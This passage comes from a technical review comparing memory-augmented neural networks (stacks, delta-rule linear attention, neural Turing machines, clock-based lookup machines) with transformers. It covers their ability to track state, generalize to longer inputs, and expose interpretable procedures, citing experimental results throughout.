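In *StackTrans*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) kept training parallel by giving each token its own stack, which collects that token's vectors as they pass from layer to layer. The network reads a weighted mix of all the entries, because reading only the top one made training unstable. Training took 16% longer than for an ordinary transformer.

The transformer with a stack was trained on sequences of 1 to 40 symbols and tested on lengths of up to 500. Its best run of ten scored 100% on parity, the ring of five positions and reversal, where the ordinary transformer scored 50%, 20% and 55%. The stack raised the score on modular arithmetic with brackets from 30% to 60% but left binary addition at 48%, about chance level.

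It is unclear how the stack could produce these results. Salishev (2026), in *Transcript-Managed Transformers*, points out that the stack has a fixed size and carries nothing from one token to the next, so it can't store a long string symbol by symbol or update a parity bit as the input arrives. Zhang and colleagues argue that attention partly makes up for the missing connection between tokens, but they tested altered versions of the stack only on ordinary text. Their comparison transformer was also weak, scoring 49% on a task equivalent to comparing the first and last symbols, which the transformer of Delétang and colleagues had solved.

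### A matrix memory and the delta rule

Ordinary attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so a network can add all the pairs into one matrix S of fixed size. The network stores a value v under a key k by adding vkᵀ to S, and reads with a query q by computing Sq. This update can't replace an old value, so if the network stores 3 and later 5 under the same key of length 1, reading with that key returns 8.

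The delta rule first checks what the memory already returns for the key, and then corrects it:

S′ = S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

Here Sk is the old value, Sk − v is the error, and β sets how much of the error to remove. For a key of length 1, reading the same key again gives

S′k = (1 − β)Sk + βv

With β = 1, the 5 replaces the 3, and with β = ½, the network reads back 4. Values stored under keys orthogonal to k don't change. The rule thus serves the same purpose as the neural Turing machine's erase and add vectors.

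According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), Schlag and colleagues brought this rule into linear attention in 2021, and Yang and colleagues made it efficient on parallel hardware in 2024 with a network called DeltaNet. Parallel training is possible because the update has the form

S′ = S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. The layer's input determines k, v and β, whatever S contains. The network can therefore merge neighbouring updates before it knows the contents of the memory, as in the parallelizable neural Turing machine. The fixed size of S has a cost: according to *Olmo Hybrid*, it limits such networks on tasks that require a lot of recall.

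### Why parity needs a negative number

DeltaNet is a linear recurrent network, meaning that it multiplies its state by something that depends on the input and then adds something. Early versions failed at parity. The simplest such network has a single number h as its state:

h′ = a·h + b

Let a = 1 and b = 0 when the input is 0, and a = −1 and b = 1 when the input is 1. If h starts at 0, each input of 1 switches it between 0 and 1, and each input of 0 leaves it unchanged. On 1011, h becomes 1, 1, 0, 1, and the final 1 means that the sequence has an odd number of 1s.

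If a can't be negative, the state can't keep alternating on a string of 1s. With a = ½ and b = 1, the state goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and settles near 2. With a = 1, it counts 1, 2, 3, 4 until the number no longer fits the available precision. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that networks with matrices in place of a have the same problem. If all the eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches particular directions) are zero or positive, no fixed number of layers can compute parity at every length with finite precision.

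In DeltaNet, the matrix I − βkkᵀ multiplies the direction k by 1 − β and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. The original design kept β between 0 and 1, so this factor was never negative. Grazzi and colleagues doubled the range of β, which lets the factor go down to −1 without adding computation.

A factor of −1 also lets the network swap two objects. With β = 2 and k = (1, −1, 0)/√2, the matrix is

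| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

which exchanges the first two entries of a list of three. Rotating three objects takes two swaps, and rearranging m objects takes at most m − 1. DeltaNet makes one swap per token, so a single layer can track five objects if every input is a swap. For arbitrary shuffles of five objects, it may need four swaps per token. *DeltaProduct* (2025) provides for this by applying the delta rule several times per token, and each extra step adds to the cost.

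Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of length 3 to 40 and tested them on lengths of 40 to 256. The table gives the best score from three runs, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mamba multiplies each entry of its state by a separate factor, so it can alternate between two values but can't swap entries.

| Task | Mamba, 0 to 1 | Mamba, −1 to 1 | DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | DeltaNet, −1 to 1 |
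|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Modular arithmetic without brackets | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Modular arithmetic with brackets | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

They also trained networks to track five objects, using sequences of 32 tokens, or 64 in one set-up. When each input either swapped two objects or changed nothing, one layer of the extended DeltaNet learned the task fully, as the theory predicts. With arbitrary shuffles, no model got every answer in a sequence right, even at length 30. Spreading each shuffle over four tokens let a five-layer DeltaNet follow about 50 shuffles.

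### Exact solutions that training misses

Later tests were less encouraging. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026), DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues passed the length test on just one of six tasks, up to length 60. DeltaProduct passed on two tasks, one up to length 60 and the other up to length 100. An older kind of recurrent network with a nonlinear update passed on all six at length 1,000.

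In the parity example, if training arrives at a = −0.99 instead of −1, the gap between the "odd" and "even" states shrinks by 1% with every 1 in the input. After 100 ones, 37% of the gap is left, and after 500 ones, less than 1%. With a at exactly −1, the gap stays the same, but errors in the state also persist and accumulate. A nonlinear update can push the state back towards one of a few fixed values, much as sharpening refocuses a neural Turing machine's head, but nonlinear updates are hard to run in parallel.

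*The Automaton Underneath* (2026) traces much of the failure to the added term (βvkᵀ in DeltaNet). Networks with such a term fitted sequences of 32 inputs, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Networks without it stayed exact up to length 512, even on shuffles of five objects. When a network started from an exact solution with the term at zero, training made the term grow and destroyed length generalization. In networks of the smallest sufficient width, switching the term off after training restored exact answers in 18 of 20 runs, so these networks already contained the correct procedure. A network without the term can only transform what its memory holds at the start, which suits state tracking but not storing new values.

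### Memory tokens in repeated layers

In a looped transformer, each position has to store its intermediate results in the same vector that the layers keep transforming. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, added memory tokens to such a network, which are extra positions that don't correspond to any part of the input. They start as learned vectors, and the network reads and updates them through attention in every loop. The network repeats a single layer up to 18 times, and a learned rule determines when each position stops.

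Sapunov trained it on 3.83 million very hard Sudoku puzzles and tested it on 423,000 others. A puzzle counted as solved only if all 81 cells were right.

| Memory tokens | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | About 55% in two runs, 5% in the third |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 56.9% |
| 32 | 56.4% |
| 64 | About 56% in two runs, 5% in the third |

Memory could partly replace loops. When training penalized extra loops, models averaged 11.6 loops with 8 memory tokens and 8.3 with 64, while accuracy changed by only about three percentage points. This comparison used one random seed.

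The stopping rule caused a separate problem. With the usual starting weights, early in training, positions stopped after about two loops, and only 4 of 13 runs got past 20% accuracy. Starting with a stopping probability of about 5% fixed this in models with 8 to 32 memory tokens.

Every Sudoku has 81 cells, so these tests don't measure length generalization. They also give little sign that the network learned a general procedure. When trained on only 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them, it solved all the training puzzles but at most 8% of new ones. Another looped design without such memory tokens reached 87%, so Sapunov limits the claim that memory is necessary to this particular design. Attention maps show that some heads attend to the memory tokens, but not what the tokens store.

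Sapunov distinguishes such working memory from memories built for long documents, such as Titans and Infini-attention, which carry information from one segment of a text to the next. Tests of those designs mainly measure recall, for example whether a model can find a fact from much earlier in the text. Good recall is weak evidence that a model can carry out an algorithm, because recalling that a lock was open on page 3 is a different task from working out its state after 40 toggles.

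### Memory outside the network

A network can also use ordinary software as its memory, which stores every symbol exactly and needs no training. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that recurrent networks need help of this kind because their state has a fixed size. A state of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. Once the network has read the question, its state determines what it will write, so it can't reliably add two 50-digit numbers, which have more than 10⁵⁰ possible sums. Chain of thought doesn't help, because the network has to remember its own notes in the same fixed state, and neither does a single call to a tool. But a network that can repeatedly read from and write to an external memory can imitate any Turing machine.

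In the arithmetic experiments, the network could create a pointer into the text, move it one token left or right, and read the token there. Every thought or answer the network wrote became part of that text. The training examples spelled out each step of the method taught in school. The table shows the greatest length at which each network still reached about 5% accuracy, and its accuracy at that length.

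| Task | Longest training input | Mamba | LSTM | Pythia (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by one digit | 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 500 (100%) | 20 (79%) |
| Multiplication by two digits | 10 digits | 1,000 (100%) | 100 (100%) | 14 (12%) |
| Evaluating linked logical formulas | 10 formulas | 1,000 (98%) | 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 12 (49%) | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) |

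On the addition task, Mamba and the LSTM trained on 5-digit numbers and then added 1,000-digit numbers without error, while the transformers failed on numbers longer than those in training. The formula task used a search command instead of pointers. The Tower of Hanoi results come from the best of several seeds. Solving the puzzle with 12 disks takes 4,095 moves.

Much of this success comes from the pointer. It moves exactly one place at a time, so its position can't blur the way a neural Turing machine's focus can. With this pointer, the network only has to learn which action follows from its current state and the symbol it just read. The examples also contained every step of the algorithm, so the network did not have to discover it. Malach and colleagues found little or no length generalization when they removed the written steps or the tool, or allowed only one tool call.

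Salishev studied an even simpler addition, which lets a transformer delete the latest block of its transcript. The proofs assume fixed precision and a fixed window, so the model sees only the last few blocks. If it can only add blocks, a block that leaves the window never returns. The model is then a finite automaton, however long the transcript grows. If it writes forever after the input ends, it eventually repeats itself. The same holds for any fixed number of models that pass visible blocks to each other.

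Deleting a block makes the previous one visible again, so the transcript works as a stack. With one such transcript, the model can recognize exactly the languages that a stack machine can recognize without guessing. With two, it can run any algorithm, because together they can serve as a tape. Suppose the tape contains a, b, c and d, and the machine is reading c. One transcript holds a and b, with b visible, and the other holds d and c, with c visible. To move right, the model deletes c from the second transcript and adds it to the first, which makes d visible.

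This doesn't contradict Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that chain of thought lets a transformer run long algorithms without deleting anything, because their model can look back at everything it has written. Salishev's result is about what such a system can express, and doesn't show whether a transformer would learn when to delete.

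## How procedures inside memory networks differ from those inside transformers

Memory networks are easier to inspect than transformers in one way. To use its memory, such a network has to move a head or change a stack, and researchers can plot these actions step by step.

### What trained memory networks do with their memory

Graves and colleagues plotted where the heads of a trained neural Turing machine focused while it copied a sequence. They summarized what they saw as a short program:

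while input arrives: write the vector to the current cell, then move one cell forward

at the end marker: return to the first cell

from then on: output the vector in the current cell, then move one cell forward

The program returns to the start by searching by content, and it moves one cell at a time by using shifts. It works only if the sequence fits into the 128 cells. If the sequence is longer, the write head wraps around to the first cell and overwrites it.

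On the other tasks, the network combined the same operations differently. In associative recall, it wrote a summary of each item into the cell just before the next item. Given a query, it summarized the query in the same way, searched memory for that summary by content and moved one cell forward, to the start of the answer. In priority sort, it did most of the sorting while still reading the input. It stored each vector in a cell whose position was approximately a linear function of the vector's priority, so reading the cells in order gave the sorted list.

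In the n-gram task, the network seems to have kept a tally for each pattern of five bits. Whenever a pattern recurred, the read head returned to the same cell, and one step later the write head changed that cell in opposite ways for a 0 and a 1. One wrong prediction apparently came from looking up the tally for 01111 when the last five bits were 01101.

Delétang and colleagues found an equally clear procedure in their stack network when it did arithmetic with brackets. The network pushed its latest result at each opening bracket, left the stack unchanged while it processed the numbers inside, and popped the result at the closing bracket. In 4 − (1 + 2), the 4 stays on the stack while the controller computes 3. When the network reversed strings, the controller's states clustered by the last input symbol alone, so the stack must have held the rest of the string.

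Other procedures were less orderly. In bucket sort, the stack network kept several counts on the stack at once by blending pushing with doing nothing, which an ordinary stack machine cannot do. Delétang and colleagues describe the tape network's procedures, such as its mix of jumps and writes in duplication, as harder to interpret than those of the other networks.

These accounts rest mostly on plots of single examples. In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) criticized earlier work for going no further than such plots, and tried to check the learned programs more systematically. They gave the same LSTM controller either a stack or the memory of a neural Turing machine, and trained both networks to reverse sequences of up to 5 vectors. Both could also reverse longer sequences, in tests up to length 10, and the stack network learned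 faster.

On average over 500 sequences, the neural Turing machine's heads wrote five vectors to cells 17, 18, 19, 0 and 1 of a memory numbered from 0 to 19, then read them back in reverse order. To check that the machine was following this program, Wang and colleagues collected the contents of one cell at one time step from all the sequences, and labelled each with the input vector that the program would have stored there. They plotted the contents so that similar ones were close together. Labels from this program formed clear clusters, while labels from a wrong program were jumbled.

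Another test used arithmetic without brackets, where multiplication comes before addition. Only the stack network generalized to expressions with more plus and minus signs than in training. It pushed partial results onto the stack while it worked through a product, then emptied the stack at the next plus or minus sign. The cluster plots again supported the proposed program. But these plots, like probes, show what a cell contains without establishing that the network's answer depends on it.

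### Copying the same string in two ways

Copying allows a direct comparison because researchers have examined both kinds of network on it. Suppose the string is cadb again. The neural Turing machine stores the four symbols in consecutive cells. After it has output c and a, its head moves from the second cell to the third and reads d. The transformer that Huang and colleagues decompiled instead uses an induction head to find the symbol that followed a in the original string.

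The neural Turing machine tracks its place in the string by the position of its head, while this transformer uses the last symbol it wrote. The neural Turing machine can therefore also copy caba, which is ambiguous for the induction head because the first a is followed by b and the second by the end of the string.

To copy n symbols, the neural Turing machine takes n steps to read them, one for the end marker and n to write them, and each step can start only when the one before it has finished. A two-layer transformer reads the whole string in a single pass. It still needs a pass for each symbol it writes, so after training it is faster mainly at reading.

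Doubling the length of the string doubles the number of cells the neural Turing machine needs and nearly doubles its steps. A shift only moves the focus between neighbouring cells, so it gets no harder in a larger memory, although small errors can build up over the extra steps. Only the jump back to the start has to search the whole memory.

The transformer needs no extra layers when the string doubles in length, but each lookup has to pick one position out of twice as many, so its attention becomes less focused. A longer string without repeats also requires more distinct symbols.

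### A common ancestor

The two kinds of lookup have a common origin. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced an attention mechanism for machine translation in 2014. The transformer's attention descends from it, and Graves and colleagues name it as a precursor. They also relate content addressing to John Hopfield's 1982 networks, which recover a stored pattern from part of it.

In associative recall, the neural Turing machine and the induction head follow nearly the same procedure. Both search for an earlier occurrence of the query and return what came next. The neural Turing machine finds the query and then moves its read head one cell forward, whereas the induction head attends directly to the next token, because an earlier attention head has already stored each token's predecessor alongside it.

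The table shows how the two designs typically work.

| | Memory network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Storing something new | Overwrites a cell, or pushes and pops entries | Adds to the vectors at each position, and earlier tokens stay available |
| Finding the next item | Moves a head from its last place | Matches content or position across the whole input |
| Doing work in sequence | One step per symbol | A fixed number of layers per pass |
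| Keeping the current state | In one place, the controller or a cell | In partial results at many positions |
| Failing on longer inputs | The focus blurs or slips, or the memory fills up | Attention spreads out, or positions are unfamiliar |

Each row of the table has exceptions. The neural Turing machine also searches its memory by content, and some attention heads always attend to the position a fixed distance back. A transformer can run more steps by writing out tokens or repeating layers. DeltaNet overwrites old values, as a memory network does, but trains in parallel.

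Memory networks and transformers suit different tasks because they store information differently. A memory network that tracks whether a lock is open can overwrite one value at each toggle and read it at the end. A transformer keeps every toggle and has to combine them, for example in pairs. But it can retrieve an early fact that becomes relevant only when the question arrives, as CodeLlama-13B seems to do when asked what a box contains.

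### A controller that never receives its position

He and Wu offer the same explanation for both designs' failures on longer inputs. Suppose a network's output depends on a position number, and training stops at position 40. A second network could give the same outputs up to position 40 and different ones from position 41, and both would fit the training examples equally well. The same problem arises with a count, or with a blurred match that indicates how far away something is, because these also take new values as the input grows.

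Comparing two items gives one of two results, match or no match, however long the input is. If a network's actions depend only on such comparisons, the current symbol, and a limited set of internal states and stored records, it can meet only finitely many situations and so can follow only finitely many rules. Each wrong rule fails at some input length, so training that covers lengths up to the largest of these leaves only rules that are correct up to the limit of the network's memory. Like the similar argument Huang and colleagues made for C-RASP, this doesn't guarantee that training finds a rule that fits the training data.

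The machine that He and Wu built on this principle uses three clocks. Each clock consists of rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 places that turn together, so its reading repeats only after

2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 steps

At every step, the controller moves each clock by at most two places in either direction or resets it to zero. It also stores a record, which the machine labels with the clocks' current readings. Each lookup head then takes one clock's current reading, in some cases shifted by a small fixed amount. It returns the latest suitable record from a time when that clock, or another, showed the resulting value. The controller receives the record and whether there was a match, but never the reading.

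A clock can reverse cadb by moving forward one place for each symbol, so that c, a, d and b are stored with the readings 1, 2, 3 and 4. It then moves back from 4 to 1, and the lookups return b, d, a and c. To duplicate the string, the clock returns to zero and moves forward again, much as the heads of the neural Turing machine do when copying. The machines learned both procedures from inputs and outputs alone.

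He and Wu built the clocks and the lookup by hand and trained only the controller, including what it writes in its records. The clocks and the lookup started soft, as in a neural Turing machine, and gradually became exact during training. The tests used the exact version.

The machine, LSTMs and transformers were trained on the 15 tasks of Delétang and colleagues, with inputs of 1 to 40 symbols. A run "fits" if it gets at least 99% of output symbols right on new inputs close to 40 symbols long. It "extrapolates" if it also averages at least 99% accuracy on inputs of 41 to 500 symbols.

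| Network | Runs | Runs that fit | Of these, runs that extrapolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Wu's machine | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| LSTM | 45 | 19 | 12 |
| Transformer | 90 | 19 | 0 |

The LSTMs extrapolated only on tasks that need only a fixed number of states. The machine also solved reversal, duplication, binary addition and two other tasks that neither LSTMs nor transformers solved. One kind of transformer reversed strings of 40 symbols without error but did no better than chance by length 50.

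This comparison understates what transformers can do. The transformers tested used rotary position encodings or none, rather than the random positions that had already helped transformers with reversal. The machine also got up to six attempts per run, while the other networks got up to three.

No run of the machine fit multiplication, square roots, bucket sort, bracketed arithmetic or equations. On bracketed arithmetic it averaged 27%, while the 2022 stack network reached 96.1%. Bucket sort with five kinds of symbol seems to need four clocks, one for each boundary between kinds in the sorted list. With a fourth clock, one of three runs sorted perfectly at every length tested.

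He and Wu also changed parts of the trained machines to see what their answers depended on. When they made every lookup return nothing, accuracy on reversal fell from 100% to between 50% and 53%, about chance level. In another test, they exchanged the clocks without retraining. If the new clocks repeat after L steps, a reversal machine should get the first L answers right and half of the rest by luck, so its accuracy on a string of n random bits should be

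(L + ½(n − L)) / n

With L = 60 and n = 120, the formula gives 75%. The measured accuracies differed from the formula's values by 0.27 percentage points on average. The same limit explains why Guo and colleagues' copying transformers failed just beyond 5,005 symbols.

Larger clocks extended the range. With rings of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23 places, the reversal machines made no errors on a string of a million symbols, even those trained only on strings of at most five symbols. Those trained on at most three did not learn a reliable rule. Addition required longer examples. Machines trained on sums with up to 10 input symbols fit those sums, but got none of the tested sums of two 100-bit numbers entirely right. Those trained on up to 20 symbols got at least 99.2% right.

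He and Wu then tested whether exact matching was necessary by keeping the clocks soft throughout training and testing. All 15 of these runs still fit the training lengths. At length 500, however, accuracy fell to between 48% and 71% on the four tasks that require looking up the past, while modular arithmetic, which requires no lookup, stayed above 99%. Soft memory can still work, as the tape network of 2022 used blended actions and scored 100% on duplication. But its training could make the blends nearly exact, whereas He and Wu deliberately kept their clocks soft.

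In another experiment, He and Wu gave the controller the number of the current step as an extra input. After training, they tested the machines on strings of 31 to 40 symbols but shifted the step number, in one case to values that normally occur only in strings of 500. On reversal, duplication and stack manipulation, almost no answers changed, and the machines were still perfect at length 500. On modular arithmetic, between 33% and 55% of the answers changed, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. Access to the position therefore did no harm unless the controller came to depend on it, and shifting the step number revealed this dependence even on short strings.

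### Watching heads and changing activations

Most evidence about memory networks comes from observing where their heads read and write, whereas much of the evidence about transformers comes from changing their activations. Exceptions for memory networks include tests by He and Wu and those in which Kurach and colleagues replaced a network's soft choices with discrete ones.

A plot of a memory head is somewhat better evidence of how a network works than a plot of an attention pattern. The controller can get information from the external memory only through its heads, while information in a transformer can take many routes. But the controller also has its own state, which can hold information too. On bracketed arithmetic, two of He and Wu's machines scored 90% at the training lengths with their stored records, and 83% and 84% without them. Their clocks and lookups were active, but most of the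 answers did not depend on the memory.

Few researchers have applied the same causal method to both recurrent networks and transformers. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) did so on a counting task in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*. The network receives up to 20 tokens and a signal, and must then produce the same number of response tokens and stop. They trained LSTMs, GRUs (a similar kind of recurrent network) and small transformers until all were more than 99% accurate.

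Their method looks for a part of the activations that holds a particular variable, such as the number of responses still to come. It learns a rotation Q of the activation vector h, then copies some of the rotated coordinates from a source run into a target run:

h_new = Q⁻¹((1 − D)·Q·h_target + D·Q·h_source)

The matrix D selects which coordinates to copy. Suppose the target run has two responses left and the source run has five. If the selected coordinates hold the remaining count, the network should produce five more responses after the copy.

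The recurrent networks kept a single running count that rose with each input token and fell with each response. The transformers instead recomputed the count at every step from all the earlier tokens, adding 1 for each input token and subtracting 1 for each response, and stopped when the total was zero. Some transformers with rotary position encodings relied partly on position. This stopped when Grant and colleagues mixed in filler tokens, so that position no longer indicated the count.

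Grant and colleagues also proved that transformers without enough layers have to recompute the answer in this way, since each new state would need a deeper layer. In some networks and versions of the task, the activations matched the proposed variables only approximately, or did not match until the researchers allowed more flexible transformations than a rotation.

The two kinds of network have more in common on modular addition, where both learn waves. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* reports that the recurrent networks' accuracy depends on a few frequencies, as confirmed by changing the networks' weights. Modular addition has only two inputs, so a recurrent network has little need to keep a running state.

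By contrast, *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how a recurrent network learning parity gradually merges its internal states until they form a finite automaton. This account doesn't clearly apply to transformers, which have no repeated update that could return them to an earlier state, although their attention patterns merge in a similar way. None of these three studies included a network with external memory.
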